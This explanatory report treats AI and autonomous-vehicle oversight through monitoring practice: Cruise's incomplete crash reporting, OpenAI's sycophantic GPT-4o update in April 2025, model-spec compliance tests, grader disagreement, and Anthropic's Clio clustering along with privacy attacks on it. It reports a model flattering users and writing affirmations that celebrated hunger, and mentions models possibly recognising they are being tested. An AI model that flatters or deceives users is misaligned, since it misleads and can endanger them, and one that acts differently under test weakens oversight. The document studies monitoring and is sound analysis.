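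The car's cameras recorded the crash and the dragging. Staff had a 14-second clip within minutes, but it ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video, from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 am, but the system sent no notification until 6:28 am, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By then, Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. He posted this at 3:45 am in an internal channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a meeting about the crash at 6 am, and senior executives discussed the dragging shortly afterwards.

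Cruise had a detailed record of the crash and understood it within nine hours, but its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

### What the regulators saw

Cruise briefed five groups of officials the next day. Its staff planned to play the full video and answer questions, because they thought the video would show what had happened without Cruise having to explain it.

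| 3 October | Officials | Video | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 am | San Francisco mayor's office | Played with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 am | NHTSA | Kept freezing; not seen clearly or in full | No |
| 11:30 am | California DMV | Disputed: most Cruise staff present recalled the full video, the DMV one that ended at the first stop | No |
| About 12:30 pm | Utilities commission, by phone | Disputed: Cruise's employee says he offered it, the commission's analyst says he did not | No |
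| 3:30 pm | City transport, police and fire officials | Played clearly, as many as half a dozen times | Yes |

At the last meeting, a fire official noticed the second movement and asked about it, and Cruise confirmed that the car had moved with the woman underneath. An outsider could therefore understand the recording if it played properly. In the earlier meetings, officials depended on Wood's internet connection and on Cruise's staff, who did not volunteer what the video failed to show. Before the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's movement the "biggest issue" and prepared for questions about it, but NHTSA officials did not ask and nobody from Cruise raised it.

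NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 pm that day and later told Cruise that it had learned of the dragging from the video. The DMV got the video on 13 October, after asking for footage in writing, and the utilities commission got it on 19 October. The DMV says it first heard about the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash within one day. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report, and neither of the lawyers who received the draft added it. Cruise submitted the report about an hour after sending NHTSA the video that showed the dragging. In its ten-day update, Cruise repeated that account and stated that there was nothing new. It first described the dragging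 in its 30-day report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

California's DMV received no written description of the crash through its own forms. The state had a crash form with space for one, but Cruise understood that form to apply only to cars on a testing permit. This car had a deployment permit, which companies need for regular service, so Cruise filed only a form with insurance details. If Cruise read the rule correctly, the DMV received less written information about crashes involving cars in regular service than about those involving cars still being tested.

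### Suspension and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It judged the cars' behaviour around an injured pedestrian unsafe and found that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre, which made it harder for the DMV to assess the danger. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

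The financial penalties came later and were small for a company backed by GM:

- NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024). Cruise also had to submit a plan for complying better with the Standing General Order, CarPro reports.
- Federal prosecutors imposed a $500,000 criminal fine that November, under a three-year agreement that suspends prosecution if Cruise meets its terms.
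- The utilities commission settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

The criminal case is in some tension with the company's own investigation. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). The prosecutors' account of events largely matches the law firm's. On either account, NHTSA's best information came from the recording itself.

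On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, so counting similar injuries would have given no warning of the dragging. But the software's error was in classifying the collision, and Cruise could have routinely checked its classifications against video after every minor bump. If the software had ever mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact when nobody was under the car, that would have been a harmless precursor. It is unclear whether any such cases existed or whether anyone had looked for them.

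### Rules that ask for more than crash reports

While seeking a settlement in January 2024, Cruise offered to give the utilities commission more data on collisions and on "minimal risk conditions". These are the safer states, such as a stop at the roadside, that an automated car tries to reach when it cannot continue normally. A car can do this many times without a crash, so the offer covered somewhat more than event-triggered reporting of harm. Newer rules in Britain, at the UN and in California go further.

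Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to arrange to assess how authorised vehicles perform on the road in general, compare that with a published statement of safety principles, and report the results every year. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety-relevant information or give false information, which is directly relevant to what Cruise did. Most of this is not yet operating. The government still has to write the detailed regulations and has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

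The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and check whether the safety arguments they made for approval still hold. They would report serious occurrences quickly and other results periodically. This is closer to an airline's programme, in which the operator does the analysis and the authority reviews it. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled its vote for June 2026. A UN regulation normally takes at least six months after adoption to enter into force, so this one is unlikely to do so before 2027.

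California's revised rules are the furthest along and have begun to apply. Under the version the DMV proposed in 2025, companies would report hard braking, cars stuck in traffic and certain system failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. These events resemble those on the FAA's sample list. With these reports and mileage data, the state could calculate rates of precursors as well as crashes.

A company that reports such events to a regulator and expects trouble over its hard-braking figures could program its cars to brake more gently, even in emergencies. Airlines largely avoid this problem by keeping the analysis in-house and protecting the data. Hard braking would also have been a poor indicator of what went wrong in the Cruise crash. The car was right to brake hard when the woman landed in front of it, and it dragged her afterwards, at a speed that no ordinary limit would have flagged.

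## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a deviation nobody had defined

For driverless cars, an analyst can usually name a quantity to measure, such as speed or distance, even when the right limit is hard to choose. This is harder for chatbots because their output is text on any subject. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have.

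OpenAI's short first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training and the tests.

### What changed in training

OpenAI first trains a chat model on examples of good replies, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

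The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9.

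| Weights (main signal, user ratings) | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Switching from the first weights to the second makes training favour the flattering reply over the frank one, although each signal's score for each reply stays the same.

### What the tests showed

Before the release, OpenAI used sets of test questions to evaluate the new model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results were generally good. It also gave the model to a small share of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people using the old version. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

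OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some said this one felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

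No deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. An airline would be in a similar position if its recorders stored altitude and engine temperature but not airspeed, because all its charts could look normal while crews landed too fast.

The user trial was also weak because flattery can improve the ratings it relied on. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which participants found sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to the AI that gave them. If so, a better score in such a trial could mean that a model has become more useful or more flattering.

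### Release and rollback

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday 25 April | Release complete; the public notes mention "subtle changes" to how the model responds |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is not what it wanted, and late that night changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
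| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | The notes report the reversal |

Users noticed the change in their own conversations. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and said the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retells a more worrying example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. OpenAI's account lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns.

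After release, OpenAI reacted faster than an airline whose monitoring team meets monthly. But it had no count of sycophantic replies and relied on early usage, user feedback and other internal signals. By the time it reacted, the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users.

In June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The new version was only meant to improve the length of replies. OpenAI doesn't say which content the system flagged, but the system already had defined categories to count, so the company could act on an increase.

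### Writing an event for flattery

Could OpenAI have written an event for sycophancy as an airline does for a fast approach? It would need a variable, a limit, a duration and a context. The variable could be a praise score from 0 to 10, produced by a classifier, which is a model that scores text for a category. A first attempt might be:

praise score ≥ 7 in two consecutive replies, after the user has shared their own work, plan or belief

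The two-reply duration prevents a single friendly remark from triggering the event, and the context excludes conversations with nothing to flatter. The table applies the rule to three invented exchanges.

| Exchange | Praise scores | Rule | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student shares a short, correct and original proof. Both replies call it excellent. | 8 and 8 | Event | No event |
| A user plans to spend their savings on a business that posts ice cubes in ordinary envelopes. Both replies call the idea brilliant. | 9 and 9 | Event | Event |
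| A user believes antibiotics cure colds and asks about taking some left over from last year. Both replies agree and suggest a dose. | 1 and 2 | No event | Event |

The rule classifies only the ice cube exchange correctly. Raising the limit to 9 would remove the false event for the student, but the rule would then miss a slightly less enthusiastic reply about the ice cubes. No limit on praise would catch the antibiotics exchange, because the replies contain almost no praise.

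Airlines solve a similar problem with approach speed by subtracting the reference speed, VREF. The equivalent here would be

excess praise = praise given − praise deserved

If the proof deserves 8 and the ice business deserves 1, the excess is 0 for the student and 8 for the entrepreneur. However, somebody has to work out what each piece of work deserves, whereas VREF follows from the aircraft's weight. That means checking the mathematics in the proof, but for a more plausible business plan it could mean studying the market, and two experts might still disagree.

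Detecting agreement with a false belief requires a second event that compares the reply with the facts. This is feasible for a claim about antibiotics, because medical references can settle it. But if a user says that a colleague is trying to get them fired, the record contains only the user's account. A reply that agrees could be sycophantic or correct, and the text would be the same in both cases.

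Duration and context also make the deviation hard to define. A single reply that endorses stopping a necessary medicine is dangerous, while someone who has asked for encouragement before an exam may want ten warm replies in a row.

An airline also gets false events, such as a sidestep from one parallel runway to another, but a pilot who knows the airport can recognise those quickly. The praise rule only flags enthusiastic replies, so the reviewer still has to decide which of them are flattery.

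### Behaviour specifications as an envelope

The best answer to this difficulty is that developers can now describe good behaviour in a document, rather than reduce it to a number, and have another model grade replies against the text. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec for this purpose, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence was only qualitative.

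The Model Spec was already in force in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* describes an expanded, 63-page version published that February, which aimed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. OpenAI had therefore prohibited sycophancy in writing before the update, but it had no release test that measured it.

Some parts of the Model Spec work well as limits. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A ban on sexual content involving minors is a hard rule, and a grader can check it much as airline software checks a bank angle. Avoiding sycophancy is a default, so a reply that would normally breach it can be acceptable if the user explicitly asks for a one-sided pep talk.

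Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that the company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and they accept that this means losing some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability". They rule out even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift, and tell Claude not to be sycophantic or encourage reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. To apply that limit, a grader would need to know the person's interest, which the conversation may not reveal. OpenAI also says that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, and a grader reading the log afterwards usually knows no more than the assistant did.

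The rules can also conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) divided the August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules and used a language model to search for pairs that no reply could satisfy together. The search found 13 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for software to process. The assistant must give the translation without comment under one rule, but should point out false premises under another.

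Another confirmed case concerns flattery. A mother describes putting a child at risk, then asks ChatGPT to say that she is not a bad mother. One rule permits politeness to protect a user's self-image. Under another, the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". A reply that withheld the reassurance would break neither rule, so this looks more like an ambiguity than a contradiction. Even so, a grader could defend either verdict on a reassuring reply. Five conflicts in 405 rules is not many, though Xie and colleagues compared only rules with equal authority.

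### How often models depart from the documents

Three groups have measured how well models follow these documents, using different tests:

- Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, wrote 20 prompts for each statement in a document and had each developer's own model grade the replies. For Anthropic and Google they used older documents, from 2023 and 2022.
- Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 mostly simple, everyday prompts. Their grader, GPT-5 Thinking, gave each reply five scores from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or more counted as compliant.
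- Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, put models under pressure in long adversarial conversations and then checked the suspected violations against the document.

| Test | Model or developer | Departures from the developer's own document |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Anthropic | 18% |
| | OpenAI | 24% |
| | Google | 36% |
| Guo and Wolfe | GPT-4o | 28% |
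| | GPT-5 Thinking | 11% |
| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 13% |
| Jakkli and colleagues | GPT-4o | 11.7% |
| | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 3.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |

Newer models generally do better, but Jakkli and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from training on the documents, from general improvement, or from models recognising that they were being tested. GPT-4o departs from the Model Spec in 28% of cases on one test and 11.7% on another, and the lower figure comes from the test designed to be harder. The tests may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but they also used different prompts and different thresholds for a violation. An airline's event rate similarly depends on the threshold it chooses for recording an event.

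None of these percentages is a rate per real conversation. Guo and Wolfe warn that their scores don't reflect how often each situation occurs in use. Suppose a model complies in 90% of coding requests and 50% of requests for personal feedback. A test with equal numbers of both gives 70%, but if real use is 95% coding and 5% feedback, the rate in real use is 88%. If an update then cut compliance on feedback to 20%, the rate in real use would fall to 86.5%. A developer would have to track feedback requests separately to see the 30-point drop.

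In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI proposes that developers regularly publish results from deployed models as well as from pre-release tests, which can miss, for instance, what happens in extremely long conversations. Chan also warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to write vaguer specs or leave out behaviour they expect to be difficult. An airline can likewise improve its figures by raising the threshold for a deviation, but that change is easier to spot than vaguer wording because the threshold is a number.

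### How often graders agree

Graders interpret the documents differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the full Model Spec and had them judge the same 5,000 replies. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies.

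Some of that agreement would occur by chance. On average the graders flagged 40% of the replies, so two graders flagging at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Actual agreement, averaged over the three pairs, was about 72%. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, expresses the gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain:

(0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The prompts were written to set one value against another, so graders would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations. But most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than careless reading. For example, one reply outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 accepted it because nothing in it was false, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet marked the omission as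 a breach of factual accuracy.

Graders can also agree on a wrong judgment. Ahmed and colleagues found that graders marked replies as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency. Under the Model Spec at the time, the assistant had to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice, and the graders followed that wording at the expense of its purpose.

An unreliable grader can still help track trends. If 2% of replies are sycophantic, and a grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of acceptable replies, then in 10,000 replies it would flag 180 correctly and 490 wrongly, so nearly three quarters of its flags would be false. If an update doubled the true rate to 4%, the total number of flags would rise from 670 to 840, far more than chance would explain. The April change might well have shown up in such a count.

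This works only if the grader stays the same. Replacing o3 with Claude 4 Sonnet in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues would have raised the flagged share by almost 13 percentage points with no change in the replies. Developers often replace their models, and they also revise the rules. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026. To keep a trend comparable, OpenAI would have to regrade old replies under each new version.

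### Drift detection and the missing labels

Companies that run machine-learning systems already have drift detection, a method for noticing change without writing a rule for every failure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 publications on monitoring and described three kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, and label drift is a change in the predictions.

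The most direct check compares a model's predictions with the true answers, or labels. If a bank's model predicts which borrowers will default, the bank eventually learns who did and can calculate the model's accuracy. Labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so companies track changes in its inputs and outputs instead.

For the April update, a check on inputs would probably have found little at first, because OpenAI had changed the model while its users were asking much the same questions as the week before. A check on outputs could have found more. Suppose the average praise score rose from 3.0 to 3.3, with a standard deviation of 2.5. With 10,000 replies from each version, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.035, so the increase would be unmistakable. OpenAI could also have given both versions the same prompts before release, to rule out differences in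 users' questions as the cause.

But someone would have had to think of measuring praise. A general comparison of the text would have found many differences, since updates are meant to change the replies. In January 2026, OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and an output check might raise the same alarm for that update as for the one in April 2025. Grouping similar conversations can reveal patterns that nobody thought to measure, but someone still has to decide whether a pattern is harmful.

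Labels would settle that question if they existed. An open-ended request has many acceptable replies, and the consequences of advice about a job or a marriage may appear months later, outside the conversation. Thumbs-up ratings measure whether users liked a reply, so they are a poor substitute even though they arrive immediately and in large numbers. OpenAI also believes they helped cause the problem. Before the April release, the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent label was the opinion of the expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off.

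## Clio: finding patterns in conversations without preset events

Anthropic's Clio is the closest thing chatbots have to an airline's statistical analysis of all its flights. It reads a large sample of conversations with Claude, groups similar ones and writes a short description of each group, so analysts can see what people use Claude for without reading the conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

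### One conversation, step by step

In an invented conversation, a tenant called Marta tells Claude that the boiler in her flat at 14 Mill Lane, Ludlow, broke nine days ago. She has a baby, and her landlord, Mr Price, ignores her messages. She asks for a firm letter, and Claude writes one.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A program can compute some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a small language model answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user is asking the assistant to do. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For Marta's conversation, it might write "draft a letter asking a landlord to repair a broken heating system".

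A second model turns this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k clusters. It picks k provisional centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters settle. With two numbers instead of 768, Marta's summary might lie at (0.9, 0.2), the centre for tenancy letters at (0.8, 0.3) and the centre for boiler repairs at (0.5, 0.7):

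- Distance to tenancy letters: √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14
- Distance to boiler repairs: √(0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.64

Marta therefore joins the people writing to landlords, not the people trying to fix a boiler.

To name the cluster, a larger model reads 50 random summaries from it and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. The model then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, such as "Draft letters to landlords about repairs and deposits". Claude then sorts the clusters into broader categories, like "Help with housing problems", so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of clusters.

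Clio removes private detail at several points. The models that summarise conversations and name clusters have instructions to omit it. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a final model deletes any description that still looks private. By then Marta's name, address and landlord are gone, along with everything about Claude's reply, so the cluster would look the same if the letter had cited a legal deadline that doesn't exist.

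Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a company could afford to run such a tool often.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test whether Clio's clusters reflect the data, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

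The 94% figure is less relevant to unknown problems than it looks, because Clio formed its own small clusters but the researchers gave it the 20 correct headings to sort them into. When Clio also had to invent the headings, the researchers judged the results only qualitatively. Most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics went under a heading that combined complex topics with fixing technology.

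Staff also checked real conversations by hand. They found 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

To check privacy, a model graded material from 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 meant that the material could identify a person or a small group. About 10% of the raw conversations received a 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no cluster description received either grade. The grader had scored 98% on a separate test with 1,237 examples, many of which contained invented private details.

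### What classifiers had missed

Clio's clearest success was finding abuse that no single conversation revealed. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. A classifier that scores conversations one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff found a second network because its accounts all used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play.

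Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, Claude rated each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Analysts then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to mistakes:

| Possible false alarms | Possible misses |
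|---|---|
| Advice on CVs and job applications | Translations of sexually explicit text |
| Programming questions related to security | Requests for an "uncensored" novel with extreme content (60% flagged) |
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters | Unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes (31% flagged) |

The comparison treats Claude's rating as correct. In a check of 200 conversations, that rating had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human judgements, which is good but leaves room for error. Still, a paladin's armour class is clearly harmless, even without a precise rating. Clusters are useful because they show a whole type of mistake at once, just as an airline's analyst might discover that one airport's parallel runways cause most of the false events.

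For this safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The strongest evidence that Clio catches misuse comes from this version, which has fewer privacy protections than the one used for the published research. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters were harmless, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

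### Later systems and their samples

Anthropic's next large study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), matched conversations to a standard list of work tasks. Analysing clusters of conversations gave similar results to analysing single conversations for questions such as how much different occupations use AI.

The later reports in this series depend more on fixed questions. Anthropic's *Economic Index primitives* introduced five measures, including task complexity and whether Claude succeeded, which Claude assesses for every conversation in the sample. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) used them to compare February 2026 with the previous November. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts that report's sample at one million conversations. By June, Anthropic was sampling often enough to show usage by the hour, according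 to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

OpenAI sorts conversations into categories it chose beforehand. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to study ChatGPT's consumer users. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample was 1.5 million conversations. OpenAI now publishes regular statistics. Its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages up to September 2026.

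Google's system, Urania, forms clusters as Clio does but adds a formal privacy guarantee. In the newest published use, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues studied how people make and edit pictures with Gemini. They also mention ATLAS, a separate Google project that covers 15 million interactions.

| Study | Sample | Period | Method |
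|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Economic Index | 1 million conversations | February 2026 | Mainly fixed questions |
| Anthropic, outside researchers | About 250,000 for each of three groups | April–May 2026 | Clusters and fixed questions |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT study | 1.5 million conversations | Up to July 2025 | Preset categories |
| Google, Gemini images | 2.1 million conversations | January–March 2026 | About 800 clusters within five categories |

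Clusters can reveal a kind of use that nobody has listed, which fixed categories cannot, but only fixed categories make one month comparable with the next. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is.

Even Google's use of clustering limited the method's ability to find unexpected patterns. For social and viral images, Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only the clusters that matched trends they had already identified from the press, social media and blogs.

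### Why rare harms disappear

Clusters show what many people do. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a particular dangerous misunderstanding about medicines, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 of them. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the figure Google used, the tool would drop these conversations even if it had grouped them perfectly, or merge them with other conversations.

Removing the minimum doesn't fully solve this, because the model that names a cluster reads only 50 summaries. If 5 dangerous conversations lie in a cluster of 1,000, each has a 95% chance of being left out, and the chance that the model sees none of them is about

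0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If it does see one, its instructions still tell it to choose a name that fits most of the cluster.

Analysts can make a rare subject more visible by filtering the conversations first. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations related to American politics and ran Clio only on those. Most of the activity Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit. This worked because staff knew which subject to worry about, even though they didn't know what they would find.

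The choice of facet matters just as much. Clio might well have missed the flattery in GPT-4o if it had grouped conversations by what users asked for. The student's proof would have gone into a cluster about mathematics and the ice cube business into one about business plans, with nothing to connect them. An analyst could instead have asked how the assistant responded to the user's ideas, and compared the answers before and after the update. Clio doesn't require limits set in advance, but someone still has to choose the questions, and choosing this one would have required suspecting that the replies had changed in this way.

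### When a model names the data

The questions can also produce false patterns. If a facet asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. Anthropic therefore advises against using such clusters to draw conclusions about harm. It adds that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompts favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. For example, a description may call agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy" or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence".

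This bias is useful for finding leads, since a person can dismiss a false one, but it makes the clusters unsuitable for calculating rates of harm. The accuracy figures from 2024 don't help, because they cover the topics of conversations and not judgements about Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings.

A pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) showed how hard such errors are to catch. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of Claude conversations. They saw only the categories and counts, not the conversations. They checked their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions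 because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading.

The pilot lets outsiders ask some questions of their own, and Anthropic has published the aggregate results. Its agreements left the researchers free to publish inconvenient findings, but they couldn't rerun the analysis independently because Anthropic drew the samples, ran the tool and reviewed every cluster. Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group, mainly to hide how users had got around its safeguards, which a safety researcher might particularly want to see. The work was also slow, as the partnerships began in February 2026 and two of the three groups had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic reported on the pilot in August.

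### How summaries leak

A cluster description is safe to share only if it reveals nothing about the individuals in the cluster. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests how easily a description can fail this requirement. It uses 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics. About 60% of the conversations contain canaries, which are unique planted strings such as invented email addresses and phone numbers. A program clustered the conversations, summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it, and searched the summaries for the canaries.

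| | No defences | Minimum size of 25 and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters published | 54 | 32 |
| Published clusters containing canaries | 52 | 32 |
| Clusters that leaked a canary | 50 (96.2%) | 0 |
| Canaries leaked | 51 of 1,835 (2.8%) | 0 of 1,699 |

The two leak rates differ so much because each summary quotes only a few conversations. Any one person's details were unlikely to appear, but almost every cluster's summary included somebody's.

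Mehta tested the two defences only in combination, but the counts suggest that redaction prevented more leaks than the minimum cluster size. All 32 clusters that remained contained canaries, and only two clusters with canaries had not leaked in the first run. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 must have leaked in the first. The minimum size removed 22 clusters, 41% of the total, but could therefore have prevented at most 20 of the 50 leaks. Redaction stopped the rest, though the test favoured it because its search patterns included strings that looked like the canaries. It would miss an identifying description such as "the only vet in the village".

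Clio paraphrases instead of quoting, so these leak rates don't apply to it directly. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. Their attacker could add conversations to the data and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running Clio, the attacker identified the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts.

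Larger samples gave more protection. In a cautious version of the attack, the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when confident, and those answers were always right. This version succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. An outsider wouldn't know the sampling period or the research question in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that these auditors did not consider an attacker who learns the study's design from one of its researchers.

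The falling success rate supports Anthropic's view of the practical risk, but the attack also revealed a weakness in Clio's automated privacy check. Across four families of models, the attack exposed a disease in 163 cluster descriptions, and the check flagged none of them. Anthropic's 2024 audit relied on the same kind of check, so its finding of no private clusters shows only that the checking model recognised none.

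Urania's guarantee doesn't depend on a model recognising private details. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single conversation can affect the results much. The parameter ε sets the maximum effect:

probability of a result with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it

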